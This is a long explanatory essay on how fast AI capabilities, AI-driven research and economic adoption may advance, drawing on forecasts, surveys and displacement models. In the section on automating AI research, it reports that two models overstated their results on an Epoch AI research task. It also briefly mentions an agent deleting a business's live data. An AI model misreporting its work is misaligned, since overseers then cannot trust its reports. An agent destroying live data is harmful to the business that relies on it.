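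The ECI is smoother partly because it combines many benchmarks. As models reach the top of one benchmark, they start to score on a harder one, and jumps on separate tests average out, much as the corn total for Illinois rose more slowly than the totals for most of its districts. A straight line on such an index also doesn't mean that ability grows by equal amounts. In *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, Gregory Lewis compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not add the same amount of intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The statistical model behind the index sets the size of the steps, and a different model could turn the straight line into a curve.

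### Breaks in the long-run trend

Progress has sped up even on the smoother measures. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown nearly twice as fast since April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon rose by 40% in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and checked how well each predicted later results. On the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests, two straight lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models made a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. On the fourth measure, a machine-learning test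 that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best.

This looks like a real jump in some abilities. The three measures on which progress sped up all rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can therefore train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Epoch AI cautions that models may not have improved as much at work without such checks. Lewis adds that the measures might share a flaw, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

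A different kind of break appeared in 2026, when the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on code from its own files. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss, in the logarithmic form that OpenAI uses, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

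The cause could be fairly mundane. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's published figures fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. AI Impacts' method subtracts elapsed time, so a burst that only made up for lost years would not count as a discontinuity. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and notes that OpenAI concedes it used little test data.

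Capability can also rise for long periods without a matching fall in loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but ECI capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). At the ECI's recent pace, 22 points are more than a year and a half of progress. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which has no effect on pretraining loss (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

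In 2026, by contrast, the loss broke its trend while broader indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a long written answer to work through a problem. If so, gains in pretraining would not carry over evenly to scores on tests that allow long answers. A forecaster who followed only the loss would have missed the jump to reasoning models and might now report a jump that users have not yet noticed.

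### AI that does AI research

All these trends come from a period when people did most of the research. Many who expect a sudden change argue that this period is ending. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, better AI leads to faster research, which leads to better AI. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, notes that in some economic models, progress that would take many years at the current rate happens within months.

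The argument for a sudden change depends on AI speeding up research repeatedly, not just once. If AI permanently doubled the speed of research, three years would bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the speed instead doubled every year, to two, four and then eight times the old rate, the same three years would bring fourteen years' worth. This compounding continues only if each improvement in AI adds research effort faster than the next improvement becomes harder to find.

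The best evidence that the process has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

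Reinforcement learning on reasoning models, rather than help from AI assistants, may explain why AI progress has sped up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Few people credited AI assistants with the earlier speed-up, because the assistants weren't good enough at the time. Both companies may have had a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. If so, the faster pace has no tendency to compound.

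Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes METR's estimate at face value and works out what it implies. Suppose more computing power and better algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so research on them must go three times as fast. That research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it on the same computers takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much, then raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up.

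The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts mainly because of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless developers choose to slow down substantially. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

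They estimate a date between July and September 2027 by extending recent trends in AI's research judgement, and mid-2028 by extending the speed-ups that staff report. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate of AI's contribution.

The size of the revision is a reason for some caution. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report in November. Either progress sped up more than the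 model predicted, or the forecasters have put a lot of weight on one heavily redacted estimate, though the forecast for 2027 will be easy to check.

### Limits from computing power and slow experiments

Cotra's model assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce computing power, though less and less efficiently. Many sceptics of a sudden takeoff doubt this. Researchers have to test new training ideas, and a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months no matter who designed it.

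Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 60 thinking and programming and 40 waiting for experiments. AI that does the human part ten times as fast cuts the project to 46 days, making it a little over twice as fast. AI that does the human part instantly cuts it to 40 days, and only shorter, fewer or better-chosen experiments could then speed it up further.

Growth in computing power may also slow. Mertens and colleagues note that the computing power used to train leading models has already grown by several orders of magnitude, that further growth may become too expensive, and that chips are approaching physical limits. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in both training compute and the human workforce to slow, which would slow progress, not counting any help from AI.

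AI could loosen the limit that computing power places on research by choosing experiments better. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks in *TasteVal* (2026). An AI model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing power for the same result. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If it carries over to real laboratories, a fixed stock of chips will support more and more research, although each large training run will take as long as before.

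*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested a harder skill by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but the method was not new to them. Choosing good experiments within a given problem and coming up with a new approach may be different abilities. If AI improves at the first much faster than the second, research will speed up until it runs short of new ideas, most of which people will still have to supply.

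Lorica reports that METR's team saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year. This is evidence against an early halt, but a year is short compared with the time it takes to expand computing power or build data centres.

Under Paul Christiano's 2018 test, an AI takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, and fast otherwise. A burst of research inside one company would not settle which it is, because the test depends on world output. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year doubling takes about 23 years. If AI surpassed top experts before 2028 and output doubled in the following year, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first, so the takeoff would be fast. If firms and governments took many years to put the same AI to work, output could well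 double over four years first, which would make the takeoff slow.

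## The argument that institutions slow adoption to decades

Even if AI research sped up enormously, the effect on society would depend on how long firms and governments took to use the results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI to electricity and the internet, which slowly changed most of the economy, and argues that a laboratory breakthrough would barely alter the timetable.

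Suppose, to use invented numbers, that researchers need one year to find a method for diagnosing emergency patients, and a company needs three years to turn it into a product. Hospitals then need four years to buy it and learn to use it. Another twelve years pass before staffing, insurance and the law have changed enough for most of the benefit to appear. The whole process takes twenty years, and it would still take about nineteen if AI did the research in a day.

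The argument holds only if the later stages are long and better AI does little to shorten them. The second premise is much easier to attack.

### A speed limit at every stage

Narayanan and Kapoor think that even invention has limits, because researchers crowd around popular ideas. AI researchers, for example, neglected neural networks for decades. Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's case does not depend on limits to invention. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

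Product development is slow where mistakes are serious and nobody can simulate the work well. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and within a few hours it played better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. This took over two decades, because safety limited how fast developers could expand testing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published debate with Narayanan, Cotra distinguishes the delay from waiting for data from the delay that arises because people may not want to be test subjects while the system still has bugs.

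Much of the knowledge a product needs is also missing from the data developers can train it on. Experienced employees have never written it down, or the firm won't share it for privacy reasons. Developers may therefore have to repeat the slow learning in each industry and, for complex work, in each organisation.

Test scores are weak evidence of how quickly institutions will adopt AI. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions. The parts of legal practice whose automation would matter most, such as preparing a filing, are also the hardest to test because they have no single right answer.

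Adoption takes time because people have to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this use raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Those gains are a quarter of the share of hours, which implies that people produce 25% more per hour with AI than without it. Personal computers spread more slowly, reaching only 20% of adults after three years. But computers were expensive and chatbots cost little or nothing, and the comparison doesn't account for how many hours people used either.

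Adoption is slowest in safety-critical uses. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new tools for a long time before relying on them.

The last stage is reorganisation. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the electric motor, which did little for factories until owners rearranged the buildings and the work around it. Public institutions can take even longer. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs of failing to modernise it are enormous and well known.

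### What Narayanan and Kapoor do and do not predict

Many readers took "normal" to mean unimportant or predictable, and the guide rejects both readings. Narayanan and Kapoor place their expectations for AI's effect on work at the aggressive end of the range among economists who study it. They also expect social effects that nobody can foresee. When the *AI 2027* forecasters asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025, and they declined to describe 2035 or 2045.

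They do not predict that AI progress will stall. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. They found this strange, because their argument concerns what happens after a model is released. In their view, neither a weak release nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against it.

Their position on AI that improves itself is less clear. The guide states that the limits would hold even then, because they lie outside the AI systems, but it concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI can improve itself. In a July conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave self-improvement as an example. He then argued that even self-improvement would not suddenly put everyone out of work.

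These statements fit together if "self-improvement" covers very different things. An AI system might test thousands of small changes to its own design and keep the ones that work. Or it might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas feed into AI. Narayanan expects AI to do much better at improving speed and efficiency, which a computer can check, than at creative research, which nobody knows how to test well. Testing small changes would barely affect his argument, but replacing human creativity would seriously challenge it.

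In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated the main claim in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, writing that how fast people and organisations change limits the transformation of society more than progress in AI capabilities does. They announced STABL, a research organisation that will study how fast AI spreads and what holds it back. They also criticised people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they want to know whether simulated tests or different rules could make trials faster.

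Their timetable therefore depends partly on what people decide. The guide describes the thesis as a prescription as much as a prediction. *Lab vs. Life* reduces it to a prediction that no fast path leads to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies, and a choice to keep people in charge of AI systems and not to skimp on safety. A country that chose otherwise could adopt AI much faster, even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the technology.

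### Hanson's argument from history

The economist Robin Hanson reaches the same conclusion without following AI's technical details closely. His post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* uses "GPT" to mean general-purpose technology, one that is useful across most sectors and prompts further inventions. Steam, electricity and personal computers took decades to have a large effect because firms had to reorganise their processes and build complementary capital, meaning the other equipment and skills that make a new technology profitable.

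Hanson counts four cycles since 1900 in which share prices and enthusiasm for automation rose together and then fell. The first three booms ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the present one to end soon. He worked as an AI researcher until 1993 and admits he believed the hype of that time. He defines a large effect as one noticeable in economic growth or in the share of people who work.

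Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business, has argued that generative AI will be adopted faster than steam or electricity were, because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that adding economic value takes far more than easy access and ease of use, and that many who have tried to add value with it say it is hard.

This argument doesn't rely on any particular bottleneck, so showing that AI overcomes one of them doesn't refute it. Its weakness is the small number of cases. None of the earlier technologies could help reorganise a firm around itself, and if AI can, those cases are a poor guide to how fast it will be adopted. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* grants that benchmarks can mislead and that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields, but objects that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier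 technology did. That objection is about the size of the eventual change, and even a change that large could take fifty years.

### Access to a tool and reorganised work

One objection is that hundreds of millions of people can get a new AI capability on the day of its release, because it comes in programs they already use and requires no new power lines or machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the guide that "deployment is not diffusion." Almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which is often quoted to show how fast AI spreads, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. The early growth came from curious people who try any app others are talking about, and two months is too short for users to change how they work.

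One of these examples also supports the critics. GPT-5 chose automatically between ordinary and reasoning models, and the guide reports that this greatly increased the use of reasoning, which a year of availability had not done. Software companies can evidently remove some barriers immediately by changing a default setting, at least where users don't have to change their jobs or their employers' procedures.

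Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access probably makes diffusion slightly faster. They also think it makes AI seem to be spreading faster than it is. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the idea of the internet while computers were expensive and websites were few. With AI, anyone who hears of a new use has to decide immediately whether to adopt it. People usually decide not to, but having to decide so often makes the change feel enormous.

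### Whether AI can remove the obstacles itself

A more serious objection is that AI could shorten the later stages. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas people had to restructure the job to fit earlier technologies. People had to redraw factory floor plans for electric motors, but an AI agent can itself read a firm's manuals, connect its old databases and write the training course for its staff. In the hospital example, if AI cut the last two stages from sixteen years to four, the whole change would take eight years, or seven with instant research.

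Narayanan replies first that AI agents are not reliable enough. If an agent that gets 70% of tasks right always succeeds on the same 70%, a firm can hand those tasks over completely. If it instead has a 30% chance of failing on any task, someone has to check everything. His team measured reliability in ten to twelve ways, including whether agents give consistent results, still work after small changes in their surroundings and detect their own failures. Over about two years, the accuracy of models from three leading companies rose dramatically, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. These results predate the models of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

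Narayanan also argues that AI often speeds up a part of the work that wasn't the bottleneck. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the engineers can answer for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work, so even instant coding would make engineers only one and a half times as productive. He thinks the other two parts are, if anything, growing. One response is that AI will learn to do those parts too. Someone would still have to be accountable for the result, but people made that rule and could relax it.

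Better software does not shorten some delays. Medical treatments often need trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years, and a trial has to last long enough for patients to get better or worse. Changing a law requires legislators to agree. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers, so adoption can be delayed even after a technology meets the safety standard.

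The objection is therefore strongest for office work, where much of the delay comes from connecting systems and rewriting procedures, and weakest where the delay depends on how patients' bodies respond, the law or public consent. If AI speeds up its own integration, adoption times will probably vary more between sectors, with some finishing in a few years and others still taking decades.

### New firms and competition

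Existing firms may not have to change for AI to spread if new firms replace them. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that startups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could adopt AI first and outcompete everyone else. A new firm has no old departments to reorganise, and when it succeeds, rivals that wait lose business.

Replacing older firms also takes time. If AI-based firms have 1% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to those of the older firms doubles every year, they will have half the market in a little under seven years. If the ratio grows by 50% each year, they will need about eleven. Such competition could shorten adoption from several decades to one, but it would not produce a change within months unless the older firms panicked and copied their rivals.

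Newcomers also face many of the same limits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect liability, regulation and customers' caution to restrain any firm that uses AI where errors have serious consequences. A startup's flexible structure helps it little if the law forbids its product, such as legal advice from an AI system. According to Narayanan, many companies that rushed to automate have run into costs and even legal liabilities, for example when an agent deletes a business's live data.

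Competition can also cancel out the gains. AI makes it easier to file lawsuits, so opponents need more legal work to answer them. Each firm must then adopt AI to keep up, but clients as a whole may get little more for their money. AI use could spread quickly in such a field while productivity hardly rose.

Some people who want AI to spread fast accept that institutions can slow it. Brown (2026) reports in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* that the investor Marc Andreessen warned a Federal Reserve conference in November that regulation could limit AI's economic impact. At the same event, technology executives described major gains in productivity. Both claims can be true, since the executives were describing firms that had already adopted AI.

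### How widely and how deeply people use AI

Economists at that conference took a position close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. They told the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, that firms determine the pace of AI adoption and that the use of AI is "wide but shallow," according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). Warsh was more hopeful about growth. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports his view that AI could speed up the generation of ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average.

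Estimates of how widely Americans use AI differ greatly. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports on a Fed staff note that compares three surveys. The table adds newer figures on depth of use from the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI (Census Bureau, end of 2025) | about 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work (November 2025) | about 41% |
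| Labour force employed at firms that have adopted AI (Atlanta Fed) | 78% |
| Occupations in which at least 20% of workers use AI | more than 80% |
| Occupations in which at least half of workers use AI | 40% |
| Job tasks for which at least 20% of the people who do them use AI | more than 40% |
| Job tasks for which at least half of the people who do them use AI | less than 3% |

The first and third rows differ partly because one counts firms and the other counts people. If two 400-person firms use AI and eight 25-person firms do not, 20% of the firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 80% of the workers. The surveys also word their questions differently, and some count uses that others would consider too minor. Executives may not know what their staff do, and some respondents may exaggerate because AI is fashionable.

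Taken at face value, the second and third rows show a gap between access and use. If 78% of workers are at firms that have adopted AI and 41% of workers use it, at least 37% of workers are at such firms and don't use it. The share is higher if some users work at firms that haven't adopted AI.

The last two rows are the best evidence for "shallow," because if most people still do a task without AI, few employers can have reorganised that task around it. Figures on hours of use suggest the same. TBPN Digest's *Fed research reveals 80% of firms report no AI productivity impact* (2026) describes a survey in which executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years.

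Executives were more enthusiastic in another survey, reported in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). They already see positive effects on productivity and expect larger ones, especially in finance and high-skill services. But the measured gains are smaller than the ones executives perceive, and they seem to come mostly from new products and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. One would expect this pattern if firms had added AI to their existing work without redesigning much of it.

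Adoption also differs between sectors, as the model of separate curves assumes. FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve Board Tracks U.S. AI Adoption Rates* reports that about 30% of firms in finance and 33% in professional services have adopted AI, compared with an average of 18%. In both sectors, more than 60% of workers said they used generative AI.

These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's description of the present better than their forecast. Any technology is used shallowly early in its S-curve, whether the rest of the curve takes five years or forty. Suppose the share of tasks for which most people use AI is now 3%. If it doubles every year, it will reach 48% in four years. If it grows by three percentage points a year, it will take fifteen years to reach the same level. Both paths give 6% after one year, so even a second survey at that point might not distinguish them.

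Some occupations could lose jobs suddenly even while average AI use is low. The economists who called AI use shallow also warned Warsh that white-collar workers might experience a "China shock." The term refers to the rapid loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s, which hit some towns very hard while the national economy kept growing.

### Evidence that would refute each side

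Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption will take decades could turn out to be wrong, but their thesis is hard to refute in its most general form. The guide calls it almost tautological, since few people would deny that AI affects society only when someone uses it. The guide also allows that human choices could lead to very different futures, even the one in *AI 2027*.

The argument would fail if many sectors, especially safety-critical ones, reorganised around AI within a few years. In *At a glance*, an index of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor state that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, so a model release followed by rapid change across most industries would count directly against them. The evidence would need to show a jump in hours of use, in the tasks that firms hand over completely, or in productivity, not just in the number of people with access to AI.

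They also plan to turn one of their projects, which evaluates AI agents, into a warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They say that crossing such a threshold would test their claims about barriers outside the technology much more severely. If agents crossed the threshold for accounting, for example, and accounting firms then changed slowly, the barriers would be real. But if the firms changed within two years, the barrier, at least in accounting, would have been a lack of capability all along.

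Hanson recommends watching economic growth and workforce participation. These figures are hard to dispute, but they reflect changes late because a large change in a few occupations hardly moves a national total. Although he thinks a shock is unlikely, he also recommends two sensible precautions: watching whatever predicts automation, and setting up insurance against many people losing their jobs at once.

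Shallow use of AI in 2026 does not refute the forecasters who expect a shock, because they expect it later. Their view would be doubtful if AI surpassed top experts at nearly all tasks and hours of use and economic output then rose only gradually for five or ten years. If AI does not reach that level by the time they predict, their forecast of capability will have been wrong, but the dispute about how much institutions slow adoption will remain open.

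Events in 2027 may therefore settle less of the disagreement than both sides hope. The AI Futures Project could be right about AI researchers even if the world still looks much as it did in 2025. The test would then be how quickly hospitals, banks and law firms change over the following few years.

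## When firms and workers are displaced gradually and when at once

How quickly lawyers lose work to AI depends partly on whether their own firm adopts it or loses clients to a competitor that relies on it. A firm that adopts AI can let its staff shrink over several years, but one whose competitor charges half as much may close within months, even if AI improves at the same steady rate in both cases.

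In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Imas, Koh and Legg built a mathematical model of when AI displaces firms and workers gradually and when it displaces them all at once. They stress that their results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

### Competence and coordination

Every worker in the model, human or AI, has two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at particular tasks, such as coding or writing. Coordination is the ability to work with others, which includes passing on information without losing any and pursuing the same goal. Competence raises a firm's output per worker whatever its size, while coordination determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows.

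The main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, a writer scores the reverse, and a coordinator scores 1 at both. A firm's competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores:

L = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores, so one weak skill keeps the whole firm's competence low. A coder or a writer working alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5.

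An AI system that scored 3 at both skills would be more competent than any single person in this economy. A balanced human team would still outproduce the same number of copies of that system if both groups coordinated equally well. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so adding more copies doesn't make up for them. Imas and colleagues call the human team's advantage "mosaic intelligence", and it is one reason an AI system can beat people on tests without replacing the organisations they work in.

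A different advantage of AI is that a firm can run as many copies as it is willing to pay for, whereas the number of coders is fixed. In the example, AI that matches the average person leaves all fourteen people employed. But the extra output lowers the price of what they produce, and the coders' and writers' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 times the cost of running one AI copy.

### The best size for a firm

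A larger firm can divide its work more finely, but its employees spend more time in meetings and lose more information between them. For a firm with m workers and average coordination c, the example combines these effects as follows:

output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The number φ, here 7/4, sets the gains from dividing the work. Those gains rise quickly in a small firm and then level off. As long as c is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows, so output per worker peaks at some size and then declines. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives the best size:

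m\* = φ/(1 − c) − 1

Coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so their best firm size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6 members. The twelve coders and writers produce 165.3 units as two firms of six and 158.9 as one firm of twelve. Adding a coordinator, whose coordination is 0.97, to each team of six raises the team's average coordination to about 0.78 and its best size to seven.

The formula for a firm's best size does not include competence, so AI that gets better at coding makes firms more productive without making them larger. AI that gets better at coordinating makes them larger very quickly. The best size is between 16 and 17 at an average coordination of 0.9, and 174 at 0.99.

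Once coordination passes 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one, because each additional worker adds more to colleagues' output than the extra communication takes away. In a very large market, almost all production then moves to one giant AI firm. In a small market, demand runs out before the AI firm can take advantage of its size, and human firms may survive. Imas and colleagues expect that regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent such a giant in practice.

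Current AI seems to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that a team's output grows with the number of AI agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the agents increases output by only about 40% to 60%. These estimates somewhat understate the value of AI teams because they ignore how much sooner a team finishes.

### Shrinking firms and failing firms

Two versions of the example show how steady improvement in AI can displace firms and workers either gradually or all at once. In both, an AI copy costs 1 to run, and people stop working if they would earn less than 1.

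In the first version, people and AI work in the same firm. The AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its score at both skills rises from 3 to 3.4. The firm smoothly reduces its number of coders and writers from 4.58 (the model allows fractions of a worker) to zero when the AI score reaches about 3.3.

In the second version, people and AI work in separate firms. AI skills stay at 4 while coordination rises from 0.80. The table applies the formula for output per worker to firms of the best size.

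| AI coordination | Output per AI copy | Output per person in a human firm | Coders and writers employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 12 |
| 0.84 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 12 |
| 0.86 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 15.6 | 13.8 | 0 |

All twelve jobs disappear together between the second and third rows because AI becomes cheaper than the human firms, even when those firms pay the lowest wage people will accept. AI improves no faster between these rows than anywhere else.

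Wages fall before the jump, which gives some warning, but employment doesn't change until the jump itself. Human firms have to match the falling cost of AI production, and they can do so only by paying less. The model's wage formula implies that the coders and writers earn about 13% more than their minimum in the first row and 3% more in the second.

The general result, Proposition 5 in *Organizing Intelligence*, depends on how well people and AI work together. Take the highest output per worker that a firm can achieve for each possible share of humans in its workforce, and plot it as a curve. Suppose all-human and all-AI firms both produce 10 units per worker. If a half-and-half firm produces 12, the curve bulges upward, firms mix people with AI, and the human share declines gradually as AI improves. If a half-and-half firm produces only 8, the curve sags and firms stay either all-human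 or all-AI. People then keep their jobs as long as

(output per person / lowest acceptable wage) > (output per AI copy / cost of a copy)

and lose them all when the inequality reverses. The proposition assumes a single type of human worker, and firms must be able to reach their best size with the staff and customers available.

The curve bulges when people and AI are good at different things. It tends to sag when the more competent side also coordinates better, because replacing the other side then makes the firm more competent and lets it grow. As AI coordination improves, a bulging curve can start to sag, so employment may decline slowly at first and then collapse, which a forecast that extended the slow decline would miss.

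Real industries would probably collapse somewhat less abruptly than the one in the model. The model's human firms are identical, but real firms have different costs, leases and clients, so they would fail at different times.

However, "gradual" in the proposition means gradual relative to AI capability. In the first version of the example, all the coders and writers disappear while the AI score rises by a tenth, which might take only a few months.

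Imas and colleagues see the early fall in online freelance work as displacement between firms, because a freelancer is in effect a one-person firm and gains little from human coordination. They also warn that an economy near the threshold could reorganise after an improvement in coordination too small to show up on any benchmark. They therefore want researchers to test both how well one copy of an AI does a task and how output grows with the number of copies.

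### Weak links

Jobs can also disappear suddenly because most products require many tasks. Suppose an insurer handles each claim in ten steps that each take a clerk one hour, so a hundred clerks complete ten claims an hour. After the insurer automates nine steps, the same clerks can complete a hundred claims an hour, and if customers submit that many, nobody has to leave. Each clerk is now worth more to the insurer than before, but the insurer will need none of them once software can also do the tenth step.

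Economists call such a step a weak link, because it limits the output of the whole process however good the other steps are. Korinek and Suh (2024) applied the idea to an entire economy in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can do every task people can). In their model, machines can do the automated tasks and only people can do the rest. Automation spreads machines over more tasks and concentrates people on fewer. People earn more than machines as long as there is less labour per remaining human task than capital per automated task.

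One of their examples has ten units of capital for every unit of labour. The table follows from their formulas, with the wage before any automation set to 1.

| Tasks automated | Capital per automated task | Labour per human task | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 83% | 12 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 11.1 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 91% | 11 | 11 | 1 |

In this example, automating the first 83% of tasks makes workers almost seven times richer, and automating the next 8% erases that gain. The fall is this steep because tasks in the example are very poor substitutes for one another and the capital stock is fixed. If investors built more machines in the meantime, labour would stay scarce for longer.

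The warning signs differ between the two models. When AI firms compete with human ones, wages decline before jobs disappear. When people do the last weak-link tasks, wages rise fastest shortly before they collapse, so higher pay for the remaining workers is not good evidence that their jobs are safe.

### Recessions

Even if AI gradually becomes able to replace a group of workers, employers may dismiss most of them in the same year. Jaimovich and Siu (2012) found in *The Trend is the Cycle* that essentially all of the long decline in middle-skill jobs happened during economic downturns. Output recovered afterwards but these jobs did not, which accounts for the "jobless recoveries" that followed recent recessions.

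One plausible reason is that a firm loses the least by reorganising when it has few orders. In a boom, a manager may keep a bookkeeper whom software could replace, because switching would disrupt work and lose sales. In a recession, the firm has fewer sales to lose and may not survive without cutting its payroll.

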